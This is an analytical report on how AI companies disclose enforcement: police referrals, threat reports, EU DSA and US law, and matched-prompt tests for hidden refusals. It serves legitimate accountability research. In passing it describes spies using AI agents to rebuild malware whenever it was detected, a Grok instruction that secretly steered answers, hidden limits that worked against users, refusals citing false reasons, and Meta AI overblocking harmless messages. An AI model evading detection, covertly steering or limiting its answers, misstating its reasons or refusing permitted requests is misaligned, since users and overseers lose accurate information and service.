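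Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week, or roughly one a week for every 60 million of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported early in the year. This suggests that OpenAI is not sending the police an excessive number of reports, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI is reporting the right people. Judging that would require follow-up on the users, as well as figures on how many accounts its staff reviewed for violence and how many they banned without a referral. A total for the same quarter of 2025 would also be useful, because OpenAI has loosened its criteria since then.

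The post also claims that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian authorities released a man on August 13 after holding him for 54 days, so they must have detained him in June. OpenAI's referral therefore came before the third quarter began and can't be one of the 200.

OpenAI promised to publish more in a Community Safety Report. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and include anonymized examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

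According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Both actions leave a clear record, so the company will have more to count. If its report gave the number of chats ended, accounts paused, cases reviewed and people referred, readers could follow what happens between a flag and a call to the police. Anonymized success stories alone would add little to the current total.

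### Threat reports are selected evidence

Several providers also publish threat reports, which describe particular groups that misused their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says they "aren’t typical misuse".

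Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of attack has happened. Anthropic, for example, describes Russian-speaking spies who broke into the systems of companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then used them to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had already described the same method in July 2026, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic alone. Threat reports also include details that a count of bans can't, such as the spies' use of AI agents to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it.

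Published case studies can't show how common an attack is or whether it is becoming more common. Anthropic reports that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes, and presents growing autonomy as a trend. The trend may well be real, but the proportion among published cases is weak evidence for it, because a team that picks the most novel cases will tend to pick those in which AI did the most.

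What a provider detects also limits what it reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company's investigators get leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Attackers who escape all four never appear in a report. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the help they can give attackers. The safeguards are a plausible explanation, but Fable 5 came out only in June and Anthropic suspended access to it for part of the summer, so attackers had less time to use it. Attackers may also have used these models without Anthropic noticing.

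OpenAI's reports are similarly selective. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a group of accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli research institute. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had probably reached few people, but thought it worth reporting because it was so elaborate. A cruder campaign with a larger audience might have made a less interesting report.

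Meta's August threat report comes closer to a statistical picture. Meta analyzed about a month of Meta AI prompts that its cyber misuse classifier had flagged. Nearly 92 percent involved developing an exploit, about 15 percent asked for tools to control someone else's computer, and 1.3 percent concerned ransomware. A prompt could fall into more than one group.

Meta did not publish how many prompts the classifier flagged, so 92 percent could mean 920 prompts or 920,000. It also did not say how many flags were correct. Meta interprets the pattern as a sign that most of these users are attackers at an early stage and that AI is letting less skilled people build attack tools. But students and security professionals also ask for exploits and seldom need ransomware, so a classifier with many false alarms could produce a similar pattern. Meta cautions that what it observes depends on "where and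 how we look".

### Warnings, fallbacks and dismissed flags

None of the six companies' figures above include counts of fallbacks, answers the provider secretly altered, or flags that led to no action. The closest substitutes are isolated numbers, such as those Anthropic gave for fallbacks and hidden limits when it launched Fable 5.

Providers have some of this information. OpenAI's reviewers decide what to do about each flag they examine, so the company should be able to count the outcomes. Anthropic could count the warnings it sends to users, but its hub has no figure for them. Anthropic could also easily count visible fallbacks, since its software already marks each switch between models.

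Some enforcement actions fall outside a report's scope. Microsoft's report covers child abuse, terrorism and intimate images shared without consent. In April 2026, a Copilot user, Navdeep, complained on Microsoft's support forum of losing access after requesting images that Copilot had suggested. Whether or not the complaint is accurate, a suspension for a violation outside those three categories would not appear in Microsoft's totals.

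The voluntary reports have not expanded much over time either. When Anthropic launched its hub in February 2025, it reported bans, appeals, overturned bans, reports to NCMEC and government requests, and called these first five measures "a starting point". In July 2026, its regular enforcement figures still consisted of those five, though it had started to break down the NCMEC reports by type.

### The case for publishing less

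The best argument for withholding detail is that criminals would use it. If a provider revealed that it catches 90 percent of requests for malware in English but 40 percent in another language, attackers would switch languages. They would also exploit thresholds and the exact signs that trigger a review, so companies have good reason to keep these details secret or share them only with trusted outsiders.

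But publishing a half-yearly total of flags, with the share that reviewers dismissed, would hardly help an attacker. The total doesn't reveal which wording gets through, and the classifier may have changed by the time it is published. Providers could also safely report rare categories of misuse the way Anthropic reports American national security requests, only in broad ranges and after a year's delay. For 2024, Anthropic gave the number of requests as 0 to 99.

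Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing some figures than others. If OpenAI reported a single police referral in a small country, local people might guess who it was about. Reporting a range instead of an exact number would solve that problem. Estimating missed cases is harder, because someone has to examine conversations that no system has flagged, almost all of them innocent. Social media companies can sample posts that other people have already seen, but chats with an AI model are usually private. A provider could instead have testers send known violations through ordinary accounts and count how many it catches. This would protect users' privacy, though real offenders may behave differently from testers.

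Companies may also fear that the public will misread the numbers. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) reported an 80-fold rise. The headline is accurate, but a company that looks harder for abuse will tend to find and report more of it, while a rival that barely looked would have smaller totals and better press coverage. Companies therefore have a reason to publish traffic and detection methods alongside the totals, since hiding that context makes misreading more likely.

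Legal risk probably also matters, although companies seldom mention it. A count of serious flags that nobody reviewed would help families suing over a death, as the dispute about Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages shows. A company can reduce that risk by not publishing the count, but the flags remain in its logs, which a court can order it to produce.

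## What the law makes providers disclose, and how reliable the disclosures are

Some laws require AI companies to disclose information regularly, whereas courts usually see a company's logs only after someone has sued. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Legislators wrote it mainly for social media, online shops and search engines, but it now covers at least part of ChatGPT. California has passed two narrower laws on AI, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed treating some undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception.

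### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 14 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires providers to state in their terms any restrictions they place on what users submit, and to describe the tools they use to moderate it, including algorithms and human review. It doesn't require them to publish thresholds.

Article 17 deals with hidden enforcement by hosting services, which store information for their users. When a service restricts a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give them a statement of reasons. This applies to removing or demoting content, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal.

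It is unclear whether a fallback counts as suspending part of a service. A provider could argue that it doesn't, because the user still gets an answer. It could also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that a safety notice doesn't necessarily mean they broke a rule. Article 17 is even harder to apply to a secretly weakened answer, because it concerns what users provide, not what a model writes for them.

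Under Article 15, all but the smallest providers must report on their moderation at least once a year. They must count the restrictions they imposed by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction, and report complaints and reversed decisions. They must also give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. They don't have to report how many flags led to no action.

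Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them as very large. They must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how the company's algorithms work and how it tests them, so they could ask about scores that led to no action. Vetted researchers can request data only to study systemic risks. The company can ask for changes to a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

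Article 18 also requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". That is a lower threshold than the imminent risk OpenAI required when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

### Which AI services the law covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with designation, so in early December 2026 only the Act's general duties apply. Audits are yearly, so the first audit of ChatGPT may not become public until 2028.

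ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in this strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Other standalone chatbots, such as Claude, were therefore not in it at the time. AI features inside a designated service can still be scrutinized. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, and the research group AlgorithmWatch is using its access as a vetted researcher to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

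It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million European users, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled this.

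The label also affects what the public will see, because the DSA requires online platforms to send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information and also "disseminates information to the public". A private chat doesn't fit that definition, and search engines don't have to send statements to the database. A ban over private ChatGPT messages would therefore probably not appear there, but the removal of a customized chatbot from OpenAI's public store might.

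### What OpenAI has reported under the DSA

OpenAI already publishes yearly DSA reports. In the section on accuracy and possible error in its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that its new moderation model had improved by 42 percent, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85. Even the actual scores would not show how often the system was wrong at the threshold OpenAI uses. OpenAI also wrote that account terminations typically follow manual review and that experts check the reviewers' work, but it gave no error rate for terminations in that section.

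The 2025 report follows the Commission's standard templates, and some of its counting rules could mislead readers. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company files warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so that column's total would include some users who never lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the associated account counts as two actions.

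Response times have a similar problem. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports with a median of one hour, and two others have five reports each, with medians of 90 and 100 hours. The published figure for the category would be 90 hours, even though OpenAI handled about half of all the reports within an hour. OpenAI explains these choices, but a reader who opens only the spreadsheets could easily miss them.

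OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of an enforcement action, whereas Article 17 requires notice for the restrictions it lists. The policy is not written only for Europe, so OpenAI may well do more for European users than the policy promises.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a small test of OpenAI's European reporting form. Posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, it reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks and did not specify which report it concerned. The DSA requires hosting services to confirm receipt of reports about illegal content and tell the sender what they decided.

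The test doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. All 20 reports came from one account, so OpenAI may have handled them together, and the answers were harmful but not necessarily illegal. But a teenager who reported a dangerous answer would have had little idea whether anyone had read the report.

### Two records of the same decisions

Social media offers a much larger test of compelled disclosure. Platforms send individual moderation decisions to the Transparency Database and publish totals in their own reports, so researchers can compare the two.

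In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analyzed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X marked every decision as made without automation, although it said in its own report that software sometimes acted on posts by itself. Facebook and Instagram listed no fully automated decisions, although they said in their reports that technology accounted for most removals. TikTok's two figures for automated decisions differed by about 50 percentage points.

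Some of these contradictions have innocent explanations. The database's instructions define "fully automated" as a decision process without human intervention, but don't define where that process begins and ends. Meta has people check its software's accuracy, and may have counted that as human involvement. Snapchat recorded hundreds of reports from "trusted flaggers" before any official trusted flaggers existed, apparently because it had its own program with the same name.

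In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion moderation decisions from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found that the early concerns about transparency persisted. The platforms' reported moderation barely changed around the vote. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms had not adjusted their moderation or the structure of the database had hidden the changes.

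In July 2025, the Commission introduced common templates for the platforms' own reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in the new format with 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms. The totals in the reports and the database should be about the same.

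| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report | Report total divided by database total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.1 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.1 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 1.0 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
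| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | Not applicable |

Altogether, the platforms reported about 794 million such actions, but the database contains only 625 million. TikTok accounts for more than half of the difference.

Snapchat may have filed many of its own decisions in the wrong category, which would explain some of the mismatch between its database entries and its own report. The entries include 1.76 million actions that supposedly followed outside reports of illegal content, while its report has only 2,961. But Snapchat sent the database just 2.45 million entries of all kinds, so misfiling can't account for most of the 19.79 million actions in its report.

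Matching totals don't guarantee matching details either. YouTube's two counts of actions on ads were almost identical, but the share involving automation differed greatly. The researchers measured such gaps with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p and q:

h = |2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q|

It runs from 0, when the two proportions are equal, to about 3.14, when one is 0 percent and the other is 100 percent. For YouTube's ads it was 1.5, about as large as the gap between 50 percent and almost 100 percent.

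X's entries are the least believable. It labeled nearly all of them as synthetic media. It also claimed to have made almost every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. It submitted nothing on 52 days, and the median delay before an entry reached the database was 31 days. X's own report was more detailed and consistent, which suggests that separate teams prepare the report and the database entries.

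The comparison can't establish which record is correct or what caused each difference. Trujillo and colleagues list errors, different readings of the rules, different counting methods and separate technical systems as possible causes. The comparison also can't detect an action that a platform left out of both records, which is its most important limitation for hidden enforcement. If a platform secretly demoted a million posts and recorded none of them for the EU, its records could still match.

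Providers' heavy use of catch-all categories may come partly from the database's poor design and not only from unwillingness to explain. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the rules in providers' terms and found that the two cover partly different subjects. The categories also overlap, so a provider often has several plausible choices for the same rule. The evidence for the mismatch is tentative because it relies on a classifier that agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

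### Error rates that say little about errors

The new templates also include fields for accuracy, precision and recall. YouTube reported 98.92 percent accuracy for its moderation of user content, but recall of only 0.15 percent. If the recall figure is right, its software missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations.

Both figures can be true if violations are rare, as with the self-harm figures in the Raine case. If the figures describe the same sample, almost all of the software's mistakes were missed violations, so the share of items that broke the rules was close to the error rate of 1.08 percent. Software that never flagged anything would then also have been about 98.9 percent accurate. YouTube's recall for ads was 99.96 percent, so the company probably calculated the two figures in different ways. Facebook similarly reported accuracy that rounded to 100 percent but recall of 52 percent.

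The law allows this because it requires an indicator of accuracy without defining the term, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out. It also doesn't require companies to set a target in advance. All three authors work for Meta, so they have experience with the problem and a stake in how regulators solve it.

Companies already hold some evidence of their errors. Each removal that a platform reverses on the original evidence is a known mistake, so successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing this minimum with the maximum estimated from an audit of a random sample tests the audit, not the moderation. If the audit's maximum is 50,000 wrongful removals and the platform has already reversed 60,000, the audit's maximum is too low. However bad the moderation is, reversals exceed the audit's maximum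 no more often than the audit's range misses the true number.

Successful appeals give a similar minimum for the number of mistaken bans by AI companies. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and these were mistakes except for any it reversed because of new evidence.

### How much of this applies to chatbots

The database studies examined social media platforms, and none tested an AI company's reports, but their findings about vague definitions probably apply to AI companies too. Even after years of practice, platforms disagreed about what counts as an automated decision. AI companies have to classify newer actions, such as a fallback or an added instruction, that have no obvious place in the templates. Separate reporting systems could cause similar problems if an AI company records bans in one system and blocked prompts in another.

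AI companies' figures may not be off by the same amounts. OpenAI has fewer kinds of public content to moderate than YouTube, and a small service may find it easier to count consistently. Outsiders would also have more trouble finding the mistakes. Other people may notice when a social network removes a post, and the database provides a second record to compare, but usually only the user and the provider know when a chatbot refuses a private request.

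Starting in 2027, European regulators and auditors will be able to inspect ChatGPT's internal records. This access will be more useful if they compare the records with the published totals than if they only check that OpenAI filled in the templates.

### California's two AI laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone kill more than 50 people. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks.

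SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a company's framework promises that an expert will read every serious bioweapons flag within a day, and the company claims to do this while knowing that flags wait for weeks, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law would not cover a false count of accounts banned for spam.

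Vague frameworks can make such a case hard to bring. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, reading the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The Midas Project could not sue for these penalties itself, because only the attorney general can.

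SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs. General assistants may qualify if they can play this role, but customer service bots don't. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring suicidal users to crisis services, and must publish details of it. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

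As enacted, SB 243 requires operators to start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027, so there are no reports to check yet. Operators will have to describe their protocols and disclose how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. In the Raine case, that total would have included the roughly 100 times OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested help, but not the 377 messages that its systems allegedly flagged. A high number of referrals could mean that an operator responds well or that many of its users are in distress. Publishing the number of flags and human reviews as well would make it easier to tell which.

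### The free-speech limit on compelled reports

American legislators can't simply copy the DSA, because the First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. California tried a similar approach in 2022 with AB 587. It required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, how they moderated such content, and how many items they had flagged and acted on.

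X sued, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these provisions were likely unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the provisions would make companies express views on controversial subjects, such as what counts as extremism, in terms chosen by the state. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in free-speech law, and found that California could have pursued transparency with less burden on speech. In a February 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce the provisions, but the separate duty to publish terms of service remained.

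The ruling against AB 587 covered the required statistics as well as the definitions, because the law tied the statistics to the same categories. A law that made AI companies count "disinformation" answers would face the same objection. A law that required the total number of fallbacks, or actions sorted by the company's own categories, would be easier to defend because neither requires an opinion on a political question. SB 243's count of crisis referrals is also closer to a plain fact. Courts could still object to such laws.

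### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

On July 1, 2026, the FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on companies that steer AI answers toward undisclosed ideological aims. The proposal followed an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026).

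The FTC argues that people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for truthful answers. A company that steers the system toward "unexpected objectives" without adequate disclaimers is therefore likely to deceive them, according to the FTC's wording as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, but it does not accept compliance with a state law as an excuse.

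The instruction that users found in Grok 3, to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, looks like a clear example of such steering. The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 are harder to classify. They worked against users' requests, but they weren't ideological, and Anthropic had described them in the system card. The FTC would have to decide whether a passage in a 319-page document is an adequate disclaimer.

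The FTC could use the proposed policy both to inform users and to weaken state regulation. The agency argued that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output for ideological reasons.

Groups that seldom agree on regulation oppose the FTC's proposal on free-speech grounds. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, warns in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) that the FTC could act against a company that praised its model's answers if the government considered those answers insufficiently supported. In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), the progressive media group Free Press calls the proposal an attempt to police speech that the administration dislikes.

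These objections are strongest where the FTC would have to judge which answers are accurate or ideological. One administration could call an answer on climate or gender biased because it disagreed, and the next could say the same of the opposite answer. Requiring providers to tell users when they have secretly altered a request or weakened an answer would avoid this problem, because officials would only need to establish what the provider did. It would also cover more of the hidden enforcement, most of which has nothing to do with ideology.

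### Which gaps each law reaches

The table applies these laws to the four ways in which a provider's records and rules can disagree.

| Law | Scored but not acted on | Acted on but not disclosed | Promised but not enforced | Enforced but not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, general duties | No | Partly: published rules, and reasons for bans by hosting services | Partly: providers must apply their rules diligently | Partly: yearly totals, but unclear for fallbacks |
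| DSA, extra duties for very large services | Possibly: regulators can request the data | Partly: auditors can check whether users received reasons | Yes, through yearly audits | Partly: auditors can compare reports with internal records |
| SB 53 | No | No | Yes, but only for catastrophic-risk frameworks | No, except for serious safety incidents, which companies report to the state |
| SB 243 | Indirectly: operators need a protocol for suicidal users | No | Yes, but only for duties such as that protocol | Crisis referrals only, from July 2027 |
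| FTC proposal | No | Possibly, if the provider steers answers toward an undisclosed aim | No | No |

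## How outsiders detect undisclosed refusals and blocks

The law seldom requires providers to disclose refusals or blocks, so outsiders usually have to infer hidden rules from how a product behaves. They send chosen requests, record the responses, and look for differences that the published rules don't explain. One refusal proves very little, because the same model may refuse a request and then answer it a minute later.

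### Setting up a matched-prompt test

The tester writes prompts that differ in only one respect. Someone who suspected that ChatGPT filtered the name "David Mayer", for example, could have asked for the same short story about a David Mayer and a David Meyer. In other tests, the prompt stays the same and the tester changes the date, language, country or access route. The tester should also include harmless prompts in the same format as controls. If the product fails on those too, the subject is probably not the cause.

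Comparing a chatbot's app with its API requires keeping everything else fixed, which takes some effort with a commercial product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in the app and over the API. They measured whether answers were correct, but the same design would work for refusals. For each provider, they used accounts with the same subscription and settings. They turned off memory, opened a new chat for every question, and submitted each question on both routes within seconds, so that an update couldn't affect only one of them. They repeated every question five times.

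The tester then sorts each reply into one of five outcomes, which is easiest when the right answer is known in advance. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word, so any missing text suggested a problem. Most of the examples below come from their results.

| Outcome | Example | How a tester could misread it |
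|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model repeats the whole article | The model may have changed the text, as DeepSeek did with one on Taiwan |
| Partial answer | The model repeats half and offers to continue | Looks like full cooperation |
| Refusal | The model declines and gives a reason | The reason may be false |
| System block | GPT-5's API returns an error about "limited access to this content" | The error has the same label as a badly formatted request |
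| Error | The request times out | Looks like a block |

A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of the real one. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. One of these refusals was for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but in more than 380 cases in the data, a model repeated a longer article. Some refusals also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license allows copying.

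Dai and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat". They needed an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5 because its refusals are worded differently from GPT-4.1's. A tester who kept the old list would have reported a fall in refusals that was partly due to the change in wording.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain the difference. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts once to an app and once to an API. Only the prompts with different outcomes on the two routes help to show which route is stricter. If neither is, each of those pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For n differing pairs, with k of them in the smaller group:

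p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from n. Researchers commonly treat a result as statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

Two mistakes can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The first is to count five runs of 100 prompts as 500 independent results, even though repeats of the same prompt tend to agree. It is safer to compare each prompt's refusal rate on the two routes. The second is to test many topics and report only the striking results. With 421 topics and a significance cutoff of 0.05, about 21 would appear to differ by chance alone.

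### Other causes to rule out

Models choose their words partly at random, and this alone can turn an answer into a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the wording. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts produced more than one kind of outcome. Even at the lowest temperature, 5 to 12 percent did.

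Repeating each prompt matters most for borderline requests. If a product refuses a prompt 30 percent of the time on both routes, a single run on each will give different outcomes 42 percent of the time. For one of the models, Larsen found that a single run at the highest temperature matched the result of repeated sampling only 90 percent of the time, and that three runs raised this to about 95 percent. Larger commercial models may vary less, but five to ten repeats seem a sensible minimum for an app whose temperature the tester can't see.

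Model updates can also be mistaken for hidden rules. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested two successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash for harms listed in a Canadian bill. Overall, the share of runs that produced the harmful content barely changed, from 58 to 62 percent. But for self-harm it fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, and for cyberbullying it rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. If someone had tested the old version in one country and the new one in another, these shifts could have looked like the effect of national rules. Running both halves of a comparison at the same time prevents this mistake, but detecting an unannounced model change takes other methods.

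Apps also place hidden instructions before the user's message. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps over the API by adding publicly circulated versions of these instructions. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average accuracy gap between app and API only shrank from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date. A tester therefore can't assume that an API with the right instructions behaves like the app. Some hidden instructions are enforcement actions, such as an instruction to avoid a subject, but others only affect style, such as a request for short paragraphs.

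Personalization is easier to limit, since testers can open new accounts and turn off memory. But testing may change how the provider treats an account, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both tighten their checks based on an account's history. If a tester sends all the sensitive prompts first and the harmless controls afterward, the controls may face stricter checks too. Mixing the order of the prompts and rotating accounts reduces this problem.

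A model may also refuse because of its training rather than a separate filter. Trained refusals tend to vary in wording, while a filter is more likely to produce a fixed message or an error code, or to cut an answer off. This is only a rough guide, since a provider could have a model write its block messages. Running the same model outside the provider's service is a more convincing test, but it is possible only if the developer has released the model's weights.

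### Does the app refuse more than the API?

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most directly claims to have found hidden moderation in apps, but it is much weaker than its summary suggests. In October 2025, the researchers sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once in the app and once over the API. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group of topics that included crime and drugs. Two of the researchers and two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious.

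The moderation figures in the abstract count the pairs in which GPT-4o judged one route, app or API, more moderated than the other. The abstract instead describes them as the share of responses moderated, giving 18 percent for the apps, 9 percent for Gemini's API and 13 percent for ChatGPT's. For Gemini, GPT-4o judged 66 of the 100 pairs equally moderated. The table applies the sign test to the pairs that differed.

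| Judge | Gemini: app stricter / API stricter | p | ChatGPT: app stricter / API stricter | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 / 4 | 0.75 | 3 / 1 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 0.12 | 18 / 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | Below 0.001 | 78 / 5 | Below 0.001 |

The difference ran in the same direction with all three judges, but it was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. GPT-4o's two-to-one split on Gemini would have needed about 42 differing pairs to reach p = 0.05, or roughly 155 statements if pairs differed at the same rate.

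Claude's verdicts are hard to rely on because they rarely matched those of the researchers. For ChatGPT, the two agreed on only 14 percent of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers and GPT-4o agreed on 49 percent of Gemini pairs, but chance alone would have produced 38 percent, given how often each chose each label. That gives a kappa of 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.04 for Claude and the researchers on ChatGPT. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 across all the comparisons between human and AI judges, including whether two answers were similar.

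The human verdicts aren't a firm standard either. Both annotators helped write the paper, and they judged the pairs together, so we don't know how often two people working separately would have agreed. Lipphardt and colleagues traced many of the sharpest disagreements to answers that gave real information along with warnings, which some judges counted as moderation and others as responsible context. ChatGPT's answers in the app were about twice as long as those from the API, which left more room for warnings and may partly explain Claude's verdicts.

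The researchers also trained a small classifier to label each answer as moderated or not. It labeled 82 percent of app answers and 58 percent of API answers as moderated. The entire difference comes from ChatGPT, where the figures were 86 percent for the app and 26 percent for the API. For Gemini, the API figure was higher, at 89 percent compared with 78 percent for the app, so the combined figures are weak support for a general difference between apps and APIs.

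The study's design also allows other explanations. The researchers ran each statement only once on each route, so random variation could account for many of the differing pairs. They acknowledge that they had no harmless controls. They added the same short instruction on both routes, but as a system prompt in the API and as part of the message in the app. The study gives some reason to suspect that ChatGPT's app was more cautious than its API that week, but it doesn't establish that either company applied a separate policy to its app.

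The Canadian audit suggests the opposite for Gemini. Steel and colleagues simulated determined users seeking harmful content, in English and French, with 60 runs per system. They counted a run as a success if the product provided the content in full.

| Product | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 62% |
| Meta AI | 5% | Not available |

Gemini's consumer app was the most permissive system in the audit, but its lead over Gemini's own API was about three runs and could easily be chance. Claude Haiku's API was the most resistant, at 2 percent. The gap between ChatGPT's app and its API is too large to be due to chance alone, but the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one the auditors tested over the API. The app's safeguards, the different model or both could explain the gap.

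Meta AI visibly blocked something in 87 percent of runs. This made it one of the safest products in the audit, but most of the blocks came in response to harmless opening messages. An audit that measured only how often users obtained harmful content would miss this overblocking.

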